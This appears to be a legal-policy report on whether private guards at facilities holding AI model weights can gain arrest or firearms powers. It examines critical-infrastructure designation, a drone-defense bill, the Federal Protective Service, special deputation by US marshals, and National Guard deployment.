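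The plans had to meet 18 performance standards. One required a plant to detect attackers and delay them long enough for someone to respond before they succeeded, which a weight facility also needs to do. Another dealt with theft. The department could fine a plant that did not comply, or order it to stop operating.

But the program gave a plant's guards no firearms authority, arrest power or protection from lawsuits. The response standard called for an emergency plan and exercises with local police and firefighters. Congress barred the department from rejecting a security plan for lacking a particular measure, so inspectors could not insist on armed guards if a plant met the standards another way. A company that chose to arm its guards did so under state law.

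Congress let the program lapse in July 2023, which ended Homeland Security's power to inspect plants and penalize them. Guards' powers did not change, because the program had never given them any. The program's ranking system is still a useful precedent for model weights. The department ranked plants partly by the harm that stolen chemicals could do, so federal law can classify private sites by the danger of theft as well as destruction.

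The program also had its own statute. The government could not have imposed those duties just by listing chemicals as a sector, because agencies can regulate private companies only as far as Congress has authorized them to.

### Proposals to designate AI

*The Invisible Backbone*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2026, makes the fullest case for a new sector. The sector would include AI developers, their weights, data centers and chipmakers. The paper argues that AI meets the conditions that two earlier candidates, space and the bioeconomy, failed to meet. Officials rejected space because it was already part of many sectors, and the bioeconomy because its risks were not distinctive enough. The paper says that no existing regulator covers AI's risks on the necessary scale, and that the theft of weights and the poisoning of training data have no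 parallel elsewhere.

A presidential memorandum would then give AI a lead agency and identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage, so they get help first. The group also wants Congress to have CISA set up a task force to audit the physical security of AI data centers and develop enforceable standards with the companies. That could lead to a rule requiring a response force, but the guards' legal powers would still have to come from elsewhere. Choosing a lead agency may also be difficult because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy, as SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* points out.

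In June 2026, the American Security Project, a think tank, made a narrower proposal to make AI data centers the 17th critical-infrastructure sector, under CISA, with federal baselines for physical and computer security. It estimates that data centers need at least $2 billion of further spending on such security by 2030. The president could create the sector by amending NSM-22, but binding baselines would probably need legislation. As an alternative to the amendment, the paper suggests that Congress pass H.R. 5927, a House bill that would extend the Defense Production Act to designated AI projects. The bill would help companies get power and equipment, but it would not help them get guards.

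The paper recommends that the new sector use the threshold in a 2025 executive order on data center permits, which starts at 100 megawatts of new electrical load. Power use is a reasonable measure of how many people an outage would affect, but a poor guide to where the weights are, because a copy fits on a few drives and a research office holding one may use very little power.

In *Congress Should Stop Researching Data Center Threats and Start Protecting Them*, Heritage Foundation analysts Tutor and Beaver (2025) call for a "statutory security requirement", by which they mean protection against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses, which can destroy electronics over a wide area, rather than armed protection. They would add it to a 2023 law on federal data centers that already requires some protection against physical intrusion. They write that this would cover all new data centers, but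 the law applies to those that serve federal agencies, so most private facilities that hold model weights would fall outside it.

### A bill to let owners stop drones

Only one of the recent proposals would use designation to give private guards a new power to use force. The *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026) would let owners of certain sites and their contract guards disable or destroy drones that pose a credible threat. Only federal agencies and trained state and local police now have clear authority to do so. The bill would override the aircraft-sabotage, wiretapping and computer-crime laws that a private guard might otherwise break.

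Under the bill, Homeland Security would decide which critical facilities were high-risk, after consulting the Energy Department. The list would have to include nuclear plants and key parts of the electric grid. The bill does not mention data centers, but its sponsor, Senator Tom Cotton, says large AI data centers could qualify, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *New Republican Legislation Could Be Arming BlackRock-Owned Data Centers*. Only guards whom the department had trained and certified could use the new authority, and only with equipment on a federal list. The House sponsor, Matt Van Epps, mentions jammers, nets, directed-energy weapons and guns. The bill would also authorize $250 million in grants over five years, and the new authority would expire in September 2031.

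The drone bill would shield owners and guards from civil and criminal liability unless they acted with gross negligence or willful misconduct. The law on armed airline pilots uses the same standard, but it also lets injured passengers sue the United States. The drone bill has no clear equivalent for someone hit by falling wreckage.

Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the bill would privatize "a sovereign enforcement power" and hand it to companies with profit motives and little public accountability. She also warned that it could set a precedent for much broader powers. Her first point needs some qualification, since Congress has accepted private police on railroads for decades, and under this bill the government would choose the sites, the people and the equipment. But she is right that the companies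 would face little public accountability. The bill requires regular reports to Congress on how owners use the authority, but the only contents it specifies are the training procedures and the names of the people who applied and were certified. It does not provide for an independent inquiry when a guard brings down the wrong aircraft, or specify how a guard would lose certification.

Her worry about precedent is also fair, because an armed response force is the kind of extension she has in mind. But the bill itself gives guards no arrest authority and no right to use force against people, so they could shoot down a drone that was scouting the fence but would have only their ordinary powers against whoever launched it.

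Cotton introduced the Senate version, S. 4380, on April 22, 2026, and it went to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The House version, H.R. 9232, followed on June 9 and went to three committees, a stage most bills do not get past.

### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump's national security memorandum on AI, NSPM-11, deals with data centers more directly. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes it as directing agencies "to guard frontier models and the data centers that power them". The memorandum's text falls well short of ordering soldiers to protect these sites.

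Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires several officials to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI. These partnerships "may include" threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, technical support like that given to defense suppliers, and "enhancing the physical and cyber security of our Nation's data centers".

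The officials must therefore offer partnerships, but these need not cover physical security, and a company can refuse. The memorandum also confines agencies to existing law and available money, so it cannot authorize guards whom Congress has not authorized. Section 4(c) gives the job to the secretaries of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary) and energy, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency. It leaves out the attorney general, who oversees the US Marshals Service, and the secretary of homeland security, whose department includes the Federal Protective Service. The Energy Department has armed contract guards, but section 161k limits them to federal property.

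An agency could still do useful work under this section. For example, Energy Department specialists could test a company's barriers with a mock raid or help train its guards.

The partnerships were due within 120 days, in October 2026. That month CISA published its new strategy, which is to concentrate on infrastructure whose failure would do the most harm and to help the White House compile a National Risk Register. In November WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advised developers to prepare for a growing set of federal requirements, including foreign-investment reviews, a data security program and export controls. Those rules govern who may own a data center or obtain its data and chips, and do not change the guards' powers.

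### Designation as a trigger

As in the drone bill, a statute can use designation by having Congress define the powers once and letting an agency decide which sites get them. Section 161A already works this way for nuclear plants. Under a similar statute for weight facilities, each new site would not have to wait for its own law, as the oil reserve did, and the agency could withdraw the powers from a company that misused them.

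No existing category would be a good trigger for guarding weights. The sectors are far too broad, and the classified priority list is based on the damage from losing an asset rather than from someone else getting a copy. A law for weight facilities would need to designate individual sites by the harm a stolen model could do, as the chemical program did with stolen chemicals. It would also need to specify who may know about each designation. A public list would show attackers where the most valuable weights are, but local police responding to a raid need to know before they arrive which armed people at the site are guards.

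## Can the Federal Protective Service guard a privately owned facility?

The Federal Protective Service is the Department of Homeland Security's police force for civilian federal buildings. Its officers have the arrest authority that private guards lack. They already work in privately owned buildings, but only to protect the federal tenants. Under current law, the service could protect a government office inside a facility that holds model weights, but probably not the company's server hall.

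### What the officers may do

In 1948 Congress authorized guards for federal buildings, with the powers of sheriffs and constables. The guards soon came under the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's landlord. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 moved them to the new Department of Homeland Security and widened their powers. The department's *Protection of Federal Property* (2025), a January proposal for new regulations, lists nearly 900 Federal Protective Service officers for more than 8,500 properties.

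The officers' authority comes from section 1315 of Title 40 of the U.S. Code, *Law enforcement authority of Secretary of Homeland Security*. On duty, they may carry firearms and serve warrants. They may arrest anyone who commits a federal offense in their presence, or whom they have reasonable grounds to believe has committed a federal felony. Unlike section 161k, which covers the Energy Department's contract guards, section 1315 doesn't limit arrests to listed offenses or to suspects who are still near the scene. An officer could therefore arrest someone for stealing trade secrets by copying weights. But section 1315 contains no rule on deadly force and gives officers no special right to shoot an unarmed thief.

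Officers may also work outside the property to the extent needed to protect it. The Department of Homeland Security interprets this to require a link between the conduct and the property, as when someone across the street fires at a federal building. Officers need an agreement with state or local authorities to act on most state crimes, because the state has primary jurisdiction at most of the buildings they protect.

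The department issued the current regulations, part 139 of Title 6, in June 2025 under the same title as the proposal, *Protection of Federal Property* (2025). They took effect that November, about two months ahead of schedule, and GSA has since removed its overlapping rules, according to a January 2026 notice in the Federal Register. Part 139 forbids entering closed areas, tampering with computer systems or landing a drone on the property without permission. Unlike GSA's rules, it also covers conduct outside the property that threatens the property. The maximum penalty is a fine and 30 days in prison. As at the oil reserve, the rule against entry lets officers arrest an intruder before he does anything worse.

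The rules offer less protection against someone who photographs the fence from the road. The Department of Homeland Security's *Protection of Federal Property; Technical Amendment* (2026) clarified that photography from public places is allowed unless a security order or court order forbids it, so an agency would have to issue such an order before it could stop the photographer under the rules.

These powers are useful to a weight facility only if section 1315 covers it. Under that section, the secretary must protect property that is "owned, occupied, or secured by the Federal Government".

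### A federal office inside the building

The government may own things inside a private weight facility, and part 139 counts equipment and movable articles as federal property. If an agency kept its own drives in the company's hall, the service could protect them, but the company's drives in the next rack would still be private property.

Occupation by a federal agency is more promising, because agencies rent a lot of space from private landlords. If the Social Security Administration rents the ground floor of an office building, the service can protect that office, its staff and its visitors. A private tenant upstairs, such as a dentist, benefits only when a threat to him is also a threat to the federal office, such as a gunman in the shared lobby.

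Suppose a civilian agency that tests AI models rents four rooms in a weight facility, and the service stations officers there. Armed raiders who come through the main entrance during working hours endanger federal employees, and the officers could confront them anywhere in the building or outside it. A bomb in the power equipment would threaten the office too. But a thief who takes storage drives out through a loading dock on the far side of the building at 3 a.m., when the office is empty, threatens no federal property or employees. An officer on duty who saw him could probably still arrest him, since the arrest power covers any federal felony, but the service would have no clear authority to station an officer at the loading dock to watch for him.

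Part 139 seems to cover only the four rooms that the government rents, because its statement of purpose refers to property "or portions thereof" that the government owns, occupies or secures. A lawyer for the company might argue that the rooms bring in the whole building, since part 139 defines a federal facility as one that the government owns or leases "in whole or in part". But that reading would have the odd result of making it a federal offense to drink wine in a restaurant below a tax office, because part 139 restricts drinking on federal property.

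The agency could instead rent the server hall and let the company's staff work there as federal contractors. Part 139 covers leased space that contractors' workers regularly occupy for nonmilitary activities. It also covers a building that a contractor acquires "solely" to carry out a nonmilitary federal mission. A dedicated site for a civilian agency could therefore qualify, even with a private owner. A hall that also serves paying customers would fail the "solely" test, and work for the armed forces would not count under either definition. If the agency signed a lease but the company went on using the hall as before, a court might find that the government did not occupy it. To avoid that problem, the company would have to give the government real control of the rooms where it runs its business.

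### Whether a contract makes a site "secured"

Neither section 1315 nor part 139 defines "secured". Congress added the word in 2002, which supports reading it broadly. The earlier law already covered buildings that the government owned or occupied, if they were under GSA's charge and control, so "secured" would have no effect if it covered only those buildings. A private site that federal officers guard under a contract seems an obvious candidate for the added coverage. The Department of Homeland Security also describes the 2002 act as an attempt to better protect critical infrastructure, much of which is private.

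However, "secured" appears only in subsection (a), which sets out the secretary's duty. Subsection (b) lets the secretary appoint armed officers to protect property "owned or occupied" by the government. The subsections on regulations, on lending officers to other agencies and on agreements with states use the same phrase. The secretary may therefore have a duty to protect a "secured" building but no power under this section to send armed officers there. Perhaps Congress drafted carelessly, but a court would have to read "secured" into four subsections to fix the omission. Part 139 covers secured property, but since 2024 courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

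The duty in subsection (a) also applies only as far as the 2002 act transferred it, and that act transferred GSA's job of protecting federal property. Reading "secured" to cover any guarded building would also be circular, because the department could then give its officers police powers over any private building by sending them to guard it. Courts could avoid this by limiting the word to places under temporary federal control, such as the sealed-off scene of a bombing.

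Another clause that supporters of a broad reading might cite has the same weakness. It lets officers carry out other activities "for the promotion of homeland security" that the secretary prescribes, and guarding model weights could easily fit that description. But the clause adds to the powers of officers whom the secretary has appointed to protect property that the federal government owns or occupies.

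Courts are more likely to adopt the narrow reading. A critical-infrastructure designation alone would be an even weaker basis for federal protection than a contract, because the owner's guards would still be the ones securing the building. A company that relied on a contract might not learn whether the contract was valid until someone arrested after a raid on the facility challenged the arrest.

### The dispute in Portland

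In 2020 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used section 1315 on a large scale in Portland, Oregon, where protests outside the federal courthouse included nightly vandalism and attacks on officers. The Federal Protective Service had seven full-time employees in the area to cover 34 facilities. DHS sent reinforcements from June 4, and 755 of its officers had taken part by the end of August, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Had Authority to Deploy Federal Law Enforcement Officers* (2021). Only 179 came from the service. Most of the rest came from Customs and Border Protection and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. DHS later told Senator Ron Wyden that it had sent 1,315 people by March 2021.

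The courthouse was undisputedly federal property, but critics objected to what officers did away from it. Oregon's attorney general sued over reports that unidentified officers were seizing people on the streets. A federal judge refused an emergency order because the state lacked standing, so the ruling did not settle how far from a building the officers may go. The city council called the federal operation an "unprecedented and unconstitutional abuse of power" and ordered the city's police to stop cooperating.

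The inspector general concluded that section 1315 allowed the department to bring in officers from its other agencies, but the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2020) found that the service's director had not validly appointed them. His memoranda were addressed to "you" and referred to an attached list of names, but there was no list. The service could not confirm that some of the officers had received training on section 1315, and some of those officers used force. The service replied that the statute does not prescribe how to make appointments, and that it had the necessary authority, consent and training records. The department's lawyers rejected the inspector general's recommendations. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, said the alert showed that the department "did not even comply with basic statutory requirements".

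Portland suggests that the service's small size would not limit what it could send to a weight facility in an emergency, because the secretary can appoint any employee of the department under section 1315, including Border Patrol tactical teams. But that help would take days to arrive, too late to stop a raid that lasts minutes. Portland also showed that local police may withdraw. The service's agreements with them are not binding, and an armed federal force at an unpopular data center could provoke a similar dispute. At a private site, the company would face these disputes as well as the more basic one over whether section 1315 applied at all.

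### The guards at the door

The guard at the entrance to a federal building is usually employed by a private security firm under contract to the service, which calls these guards protective security officers. About 13,000 of them work at roughly 2,500 of the 9,000 or so facilities that the service protects, according to GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025). They screen visitors and may detain someone who refuses to remove a prohibited item, but they must leave the arrest to the service's officers. Section 1315 lets the secretary give officers' powers only to the department's own employees, so contract guards cannot have them. An AI company's guards could not get those powers either, even under a contract with the service.

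The contract guards have a poor record at screening. In 2024 GAO investigators tested guards at 14 federal buildings, 11 of them high-risk, by bringing in a bag that held a baton, pepper spray or a multipurpose tool with a knife among ordinary belongings. The guards found the item in 14 of 27 tests. GAO did not choose the buildings as a representative sample, but the service's own tests gave a similar result. The service ran 529 tests from 2020 through 2023, and guards missed the item in about half of the 488 with usable records. It attributed most of the failures to a "human factor", which is too vague to help fix them.

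The problem dates back to at least 2009, when GAO investigators carried bomb components past guards at 10 high-security buildings in four cities. GAO says all four recommendations from the 2025 report, three of them on covert testing, were still open after the service and the department sent updates in May 2026.

These tests measure bag searches, so they are weak evidence of how the guards would perform in a gunfight. GAO credits contract guards with stopping three armed attacks between 2019 and 2022. But bag searches matter at a facility that holds model weights, because an employee may try to bring in a recording device or take out a drive, and a guard who misses a police baton is likely to miss a drive the size of a phone.

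Staffing is a problem too. Since fiscal year 2022 the tax agency has closed 30 of its help centers for a full day because guards did not turn up, and Social Security offices have closed 510 times for hours or whole days. The service responds that fewer than 1 percent of contracted guard hours go unfilled. A weight facility can't deal with a missing guard by closing for the day, because the weights would still need protection.

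The service could try to use its own officers instead. Keeping ten on duty around the clock takes at least 42 officers working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for leave and training. That is nearly 5 percent of its officers nationwide, so about 21 such sites would use all of them.

### What the service could do, and who would command

Under present law, an agency with a real need for space in a weight facility could rent some and ask the service to protect it. The agency would have to pay for this, because the service gets no direct appropriation and is funded by fees from the agencies it protects. Part 139 provides for charging federal agencies and does not mention private customers, so the company could not simply buy protection as a federal tenant does. Renting space to an agency would protect the server hall only incidentally.

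Congress would have to amend section 1315 before the service could protect the hall itself. The simplest change would add "secured" to the subsections on officers and regulations, and define the word to include private sites that the secretary has approved under a written agreement. Congress would also have to let the service charge the owner and hire more officers. If the company wanted its own guards to have arrest authority, Congress would need to further amend the section to drop the rule that only the department's employees qualify.

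The company would have little say over federal officers in its building. They answer to the service's director and, through him, to the secretary, who could move them to another city during a crisis. In buildings with several federal tenants, a committee of the tenants, the service and the agency that holds the lease decides on security measures. The private owner has no seat on it. Under a 2024 law, the committee has 90 days to answer a recommendation from the service and may refuse it if it gives reasons. If one small testing office were the only federal tenant, its senior official would probably decide whether to pay for a patrol.

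Federal Protective Service officers are subject to better public oversight than private guards. They work under guidelines that the attorney general approved in 2005, and the department's inspector general can investigate them, as he did after Portland. However, suing federal officers has its own obstacles. Section 1315 gives the officers no command over the company's guards, so the agency and the company would have to agree in advance who gives orders when both respond to the same alarm.

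## Can a company's guards be sworn in as deputy US marshals?

Special deputation temporarily grants a deputy US marshal's powers to someone outside the Marshals Service. It needs no new statute, and unlike the law on the Federal Protective Service, it can cover private companies' employees. The Justice Department could probably swear in the guards at a facility that holds model weights within a week or two if its leaders wanted to. But a special deputy has to do federal law-enforcement work, and guarding a company's property usually doesn't qualify.

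### How special deputation works

The Marshals Service is a bureau of the Justice Department, and the attorney general directs it under section 561 of Title 28. Under section 566, *Powers and duties*, the Service's primary mission is to protect the federal courts and enforce their orders. The section also requires the Service to "command all necessary assistance" in doing its work. That power dates to 1789, when Congress gave marshals something like a sheriff's right to summon citizens to help.

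Neither section mentions special deputies. They appear in a short Justice Department rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special deputation*, which lets the Service's director deputize four groups:

- Justice Department employees
- federal, state and local police, when the Service's law-enforcement needs require it
- employees of private security companies who provide courtroom security for federal judges
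- other people whom the associate attorney general, a senior Justice Department official, designates

A weight facility's guards would have to come in through the last group, for which the rule sets no criteria.

Most special deputies are police officers who join federal task forces. In a typical case from 2026, the U.S. Marshals Service swore in officers from 44 state and local agencies to help protect the country's 250th birthday celebrations, according to its *U.S. Marshals Deputize State, Local Law Enforcement from Across Nation*.

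The Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the U.S. Marshals Service's Special Deputation Authority* (2024) describes the usual procedure. A federal agency sponsors the applicant and explains why he needs the powers. His employer consents in writing and confirms that he is not under internal investigation. A small office in the Marshals Service then checks his eligibility. Under a 1999 memorandum, the deputy attorney general's office must also approve certain requests, including those for protective details and any that are "sufficiently controversial". A request from an AI company would surely meet that description. An approved applicant's powers begin when he takes an oath.

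Applicants must be US citizens who work for a police agency or another agency the department has approved. They also need basic law-enforcement training, a firearms qualification and at least a year's experience at an agency with general arrest authority. Former police officers could meet the training and experience rules, but many private guards could not. The deputy attorney general and a few senior Marshals Service officials can make exceptions, according to the Service's policy, as quoted in a records request by the watchdog group CREW (2025).

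Every deputation must have an expiration date. The Service's policy sets terms of one to three years for individuals, depending on the category.

A special deputy with full powers may carry a firearm and make the same arrests as a Federal Protective Service officer, including arrests for stealing trade secrets. The deputy could also escort a truck of encrypted drives from state to state. A 1983 Justice Department opinion called a marshal's authority "the easiest and possibly the only practical legal means" of carrying guns across state lines. The Marshals Service can limit these powers to particular hours, places or purposes.

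Deputation would not let a guard shoot an unarmed man running for the fence with stolen weights. Special deputies agree to follow either the Justice Department's deadly force policy, which allows such force only to protect life, or their own employer's policy. A company could write a looser policy, but the constitutional limits on police would still apply to its deputized guards.

### Whether guarding weights is federal work

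The most useful legal guidance is *Special Deputations of Private Citizens Providing Security to a Former Cabinet Member* (1983), an opinion by the U.S. Department of Justice's Office of Legal Counsel. Since 1978, the U.S. Marshals Service had deputized four bodyguards who worked for the former cabinet member, called Mr. A in the opinion. In 1982, Mr. A asked for three more deputies, and for badges, because people doubted the papers his guards carried. Of the 637 special deputations then in force, his four were the only ones for the private protection of a private person.

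The office advised against all of them. It concluded that the director had no authority to deputize private citizens, and that the attorney general could do so only to further a federal law-enforcement function within the Service's authority. The department has since rewritten the rule to allow private guards to be deputized, so the first conclusion is out of date. The second probably still holds because it rests on the statutes.

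A company's guards are unlikely to qualify as deputy marshals just because stealing weights for a foreign government is economic espionage, a federal felony. Bank robbery is a federal crime too, and bank guards have not been made deputy marshals because of it. The factors in the U.S. Department of Justice opinion include whether marshals have legal authority to do the job themselves, whether they would normally do it, and whether an emergency or an unusual workload prevents them. Other factors are what Congress intended, how well the Marshals Service could control the deputies, and who might be liable for them.

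On an ordinary day, most of these points count against deputizing a weight facility's guards. Marshals do not guard private data centers, so the company's guards would not relieve them of any work. Congress has passed separate laws for guards at nuclear plants and the oil reserve, and for armed airline pilots, which suggests it expects to choose for itself which private employees get federal powers.

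The opinion does leave two openings. One is a "particular, serious threat" of a federal crime, which might justify protecting people who would otherwise have to protect themselves. Suppose the FBI learned that a foreign team was preparing to raid a laboratory. Stopping it would be federal work, the marshals might be short of people, and guards who already knew the building would be useful. That argument could support a deputation for as long as the threat lasted. It is a much weaker basis for a permanent force, because the general possibility that someone may want the weights never ends.

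The other possible route is government work. In 1983 some contractors' employees at military sites held special deputations, and the office accepted that they were performing a federal function. A company that ran models for the armed forces, or stored the government's own copy of a model, could make a similar case. The deputation might then cover only that work, not the servers used for paying customers.

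Either way, the company would need a federal sponsor. NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI, encourages agencies to help protect data centers, but not every agency would be a suitable sponsor. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the Marshals Service had deputized an intelligence agency's staff at that agency's request, although the agency had no law-enforcement authority and so could not sponsor anyone. The FBI would be a safer choice because it investigates economic espionage.

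If the department stretched the rule to deputize a company's guards, the company might not learn of the problem until a captured raider was prosecuted. Officials told the auditors that a defense lawyer could attack a prosecution by arguing that a task force officer's deputation had lapsed. The raider could similarly argue that a guard's deputation was never valid.

### The guards at federal courthouses

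The Marshals Service already deputizes thousands of private guards. They work for security companies that it hires to staff federal courthouses, and it calls them court security officers. They screen visitors, patrol the building and help at sensitive trials. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General counted 7,769 of them between fiscal years 2020 and 2023. According to HSToday, the 2015 budget for these contracts was $373 million for 440 court facilities, or about $850,000 per facility.

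The arrangement shows that a guard employed by a private company can hold government powers. But it has a stronger legal basis than an AI company's arrangement would. Protecting the courts is the Marshals Service's primary mission, and the rule names courtroom guards. The government is also the security company's customer, so it can write its requirements into the contract, whereas an AI company's guards would serve a private customer.

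Even with those advantages, the Service kept poor track of its courthouse deputies. The auditors tested 31 deputations and found that 6 lacked documents showing that the guard had been deputized or had properly taken the oath. Until April 2024 the courthouse deputations had no expiration date, although the rule requires one. The Service then ordered new oaths that last five years. The Service also relied on the security companies to investigate their own guards, and some significant misconduct never reached the Service's internal investigators or the inspector general.

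The inspector general recommended a proper policy for these deputations. In July 2026 the DOJ OIG website still listed that recommendation as "resolved", which the office uses to mean that the agency has agreed to act but has not finished.

### Elon Musk's bodyguards

In February 2025 the U.S. Marshals Service deputized members of Elon Musk's private security team, according to CNN (2025) and CBS News' *Elon Musk's private security detail deputized by U.S. Marshals Service, sources say*. Musk was then running the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting office, as a temporary federal employee. Emails and memos in the Service's *Fourth Interim Response to Freedom of Information Act Request No. 2025-USMS-000897* (2026) show that the process can move quickly.

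On the evening of February 6, a senior Service official wrote to the deputy attorney general's office to start arranging the deputations. The next day he signed a memo that cited "significant and credible threats" and recommended a two-year term. The memo's entries for consultation and other stakeholders are both "None". By February 10 the deputy attorney general's office had approved the request, which came from the White House, according to an internal email. The Service was by then arranging to swear in guards in Austin on February 11 and 12.

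Some of the guards had not completed basic police training or had less than a year's experience at an agency with arrest authority. The same official waived both requirements in an email dated February 13, after the first oaths were due. According to the memo, the Service would keep checking applications after the approval because the request was urgent.

The deputations covered only Musk's personal protection. The Service said at the time that they did not let the guards make arrests, according to *U.S. marshals waived training rules for Musk's armed DOGE security, emails show* (NBC News, 2026). NBC News could not establish whether the Service had ended the deputations. Their purpose, as worded in the memo, ended when Musk left the government in May 2025.

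For an AI company, this episode is good evidence of how quickly guards can be deputized, but poor evidence that deputizing them would be legal. Musk held a federal position, which at least connected his protection to government business. Mr. A had left office, and guards at a server hall would not be protecting someone in a federal position either. The episode also shows that the training rules may not be followed when the White House wants something. That would be a more serious problem at a weight facility, where the guards would need to make arrests and might have to fight trained raiders.

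### The railroads' deputies in 1894

The best-known warning about privately paid deputies comes from the Pullman strike. In May 1894, workers who built Pullman railroad cars near Chicago struck over wage cuts, and in late June a national union began boycotting trains that carried the cars. The railroads coordinated their response through an association of their managers. Attorney General Richard Olney, a former railroad lawyer, obtained a court order against the boycott, and the marshal in Chicago swore in thousands of deputies to enforce it.

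A commission appointed by President Grover Cleveland found that the railroads had selected, armed and paid 3,600 of the deputies. These men worked as railroad employees and federal officers at the same time, and no government official directly controlled them while they used federal authority. The commission called this "a bad precedent, that might well lead to serious consequences". Chicago's police superintendent told the commission that some deputies were in jail for highway robbery and had been wearing their badges when they were arrested.

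The deputies did have a federal mission, since they were enforcing a court order and keeping the mail moving, and in 1895 the Supreme Court upheld the government's power to seek that order. So a weight facility could satisfy the Office of Legal Counsel's test and still repeat the railroads' mistake. A few dozen vetted guards at a fixed site are much less dangerous than 3,600 men hired in a hurry during a strike, but the company would still choose them, pay them and write their shift orders.

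### The Anti-Pinkerton Act

Another law from the same period, the Anti-Pinkerton Act, seems at first to be an obstacle. Congress passed it after a steel company sent about 300 armed agents of the Pinkerton detective agency to its mill at Homestead, Pennsylvania, in 1892, where they fought a gun battle with strikers. The act, now section 3108 of Title 5, bars the government from employing anyone who works for the Pinkerton agency "or similar organization".

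The act probably does not prevent a company's guards from being deputized. In *United States ex rel. Weinberger v. Equifax* (1977), a federal appeals court held that an organization is "similar" only if it offers quasi-military armed forces for hire. Federal contracting rules adopted that reading and added that a firm does not become such a force just because its guards carry guns. Without that rule, the Marshals Service would struggle to staff courthouses with contractors' armed guards. The act is even less likely to apply to guards whom an AI company employs directly, since the company does not hire them out. A deputy who draws no government pay is also probably not "employed" by the government under the act.

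The risk is higher if the company hires an outside firm. A contractor that advertises teams of former soldiers with rifles, trained to defeat an assault, is closer to a quasi-military force for hire than a firm that checks bags is. The company could reduce the risk by employing the response force directly.

### Orders, revocation and use as a stopgap

Special deputies are supposed to act under federal supervision. On a night shift at a facility that holds model weights, though, a deputized guard would take orders from the company's security manager. Suppose the manager suspects an engineer of passing files to a journalist and tells the guard to hold her. The guard could plausibly cite theft of trade secrets, which is a federal felony. But he may have little evidence, and he has a strong reason to please the manager, who decides on promotions.

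The Commerce Department's experience suggests that a deputation needs precise wording. The Marshals Service deputized some of the department's staff to protect the commerce secretary and the department's "critical assets". Their unit took that phrase to cover investigations of espionage, organized crime and money laundering, and the Service ended the deputations in 2021. "Protecting model weights" could be read just as broadly. A safer text would limit the powers to armed intrusion and theft in progress at a named site, and require the guards to hand anyone they detain over to the FBI.

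The Service has few people to enforce such limits. During the four years that DOJ OIG audited, its main deputation office had two officials and at most four contractors. The office processed 29,495 requests in that time and approved 26,893 applications, about 91 percent. Misconduct by deputies should go to the inspector general. This protects the public better than a company's internal inquiry, but only if somebody reports the misconduct.

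A new administration could probably revoke the deputations immediately, and so could the current one if it fell out with the company. The rule doesn't require a hearing or a reason, and the 1983 opinion suggested that the Service consider revoking Mr. A's deputations before they expired. A company that depended on deputations would therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with whoever was in power. It should also keep its guards' state licenses and gun permits current, because otherwise some of them might have to stop carrying guns the day the deputation ended.

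These weaknesses matter less if the arrangement is short. After a specific threat, the Justice Department could deputize selected guards for 90 days, with the FBI as sponsor, while the company strengthened its doors and Congress considered a statute. The training requirements should still apply, so the guards chosen should be former police officers. A career deputy marshal should command the force on every shift. Keeping one on site around the clock would take at least five deputy marshals. That is a small number for one laboratory, but a heavy commitment for an agency whose main job is protecting the courts.

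## Can the National Guard or the regular military guard a private facility?

A governor can post National Guard troops at a private facility. After September 11, 2001, several governors posted them at privately owned nuclear plants, and one state kept them there for seven years. Federal troops are harder to use, because the president needs a specific legal ground to post them at a company's site, and recent court decisions have narrowed those grounds. Even a governor's troops would be better suited to an emergency than to permanent duty.

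### Three kinds of Guard duty

The National Guard is the states' part-time military force, though the president can also call it up. It had about 457,000 members at the time of GAO's *Reserve Forces* (2004), and most of them trained one weekend a month and two weeks a year. Their legal status on a given day determines who commands them, who pays them and whether they may enforce the law.

| Status | Commander | Who pays | Posse Comitatus Act |
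|---|---|---|---|
| State active duty | Governor | State | Does not apply |
| Title 32 | Governor | Federal government | Does not apply |
| Title 10 | President | Federal government | Applies |

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to use the Army or the other federal armed services to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The Act does not apply to Guard members under a governor's command, but once the president calls them into federal service, they face the same limits as regular soldiers.

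A soldier whom the act does not cover still needs authority under state law to make arrests, and the states differ. Some give Guard members on state duty the powers of a peace officer, while in others they may need a police officer with them to make an arrest.

### Standing guard and enforcing the law

The act does not mention guard duty, so courts have had to decide what counts as executing the laws. Several of the leading cases arose from the 1973 siege at Wounded Knee, South Dakota, where the Army lent federal agents equipment and advice. Judges asked whether soldiers took a direct, active part in police work, and whether they exercised regulatory or compulsory power over civilians. Defense Department rules generally bar federal troops from making arrests, searches and seizures for civilian police.

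A federal soldier who stands at the fence of a facility holding model weights and reports what he sees is probably not doing police work. He may also shoot back at raiders who attack him or the people near him. His legal position is weaker if he searches an engineer's bag, or catches a man photographing the fence and holds him for the police. The company's own guards could do those jobs, with soldiers as backup, but that division would fail during a theft, because chasing and seizing a man with stolen drives is ordinary police work.

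One provision of the military's standing rules on force inside the United States lets federal troops use deadly force to prevent the sabotage of critical infrastructure, if the president has designated it and determined that damage to it would create an imminent threat of death or serious injury. A data center that hospitals depend on could conceivably qualify. But the provision concerns sabotage, so it would not obviously let a soldier shoot a thief who copies the weights and leaves the machines running. It also does not authorize the president to send the troops.

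### Guard troops at nuclear plants

Commercial nuclear plants already had armed guards in 2001. Nearly half the plants had failed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's mock attacks over the previous decade, according to Physics Today's *Security at US Nuclear Power Plants Boosted after Terrorist Attacks* (2001). By early November, the magazine reported, 10 states had sent small numbers of National Guard and Coast Guard personnel to their plants. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, counted 13 states with Guard troops at plants, some only temporarily.

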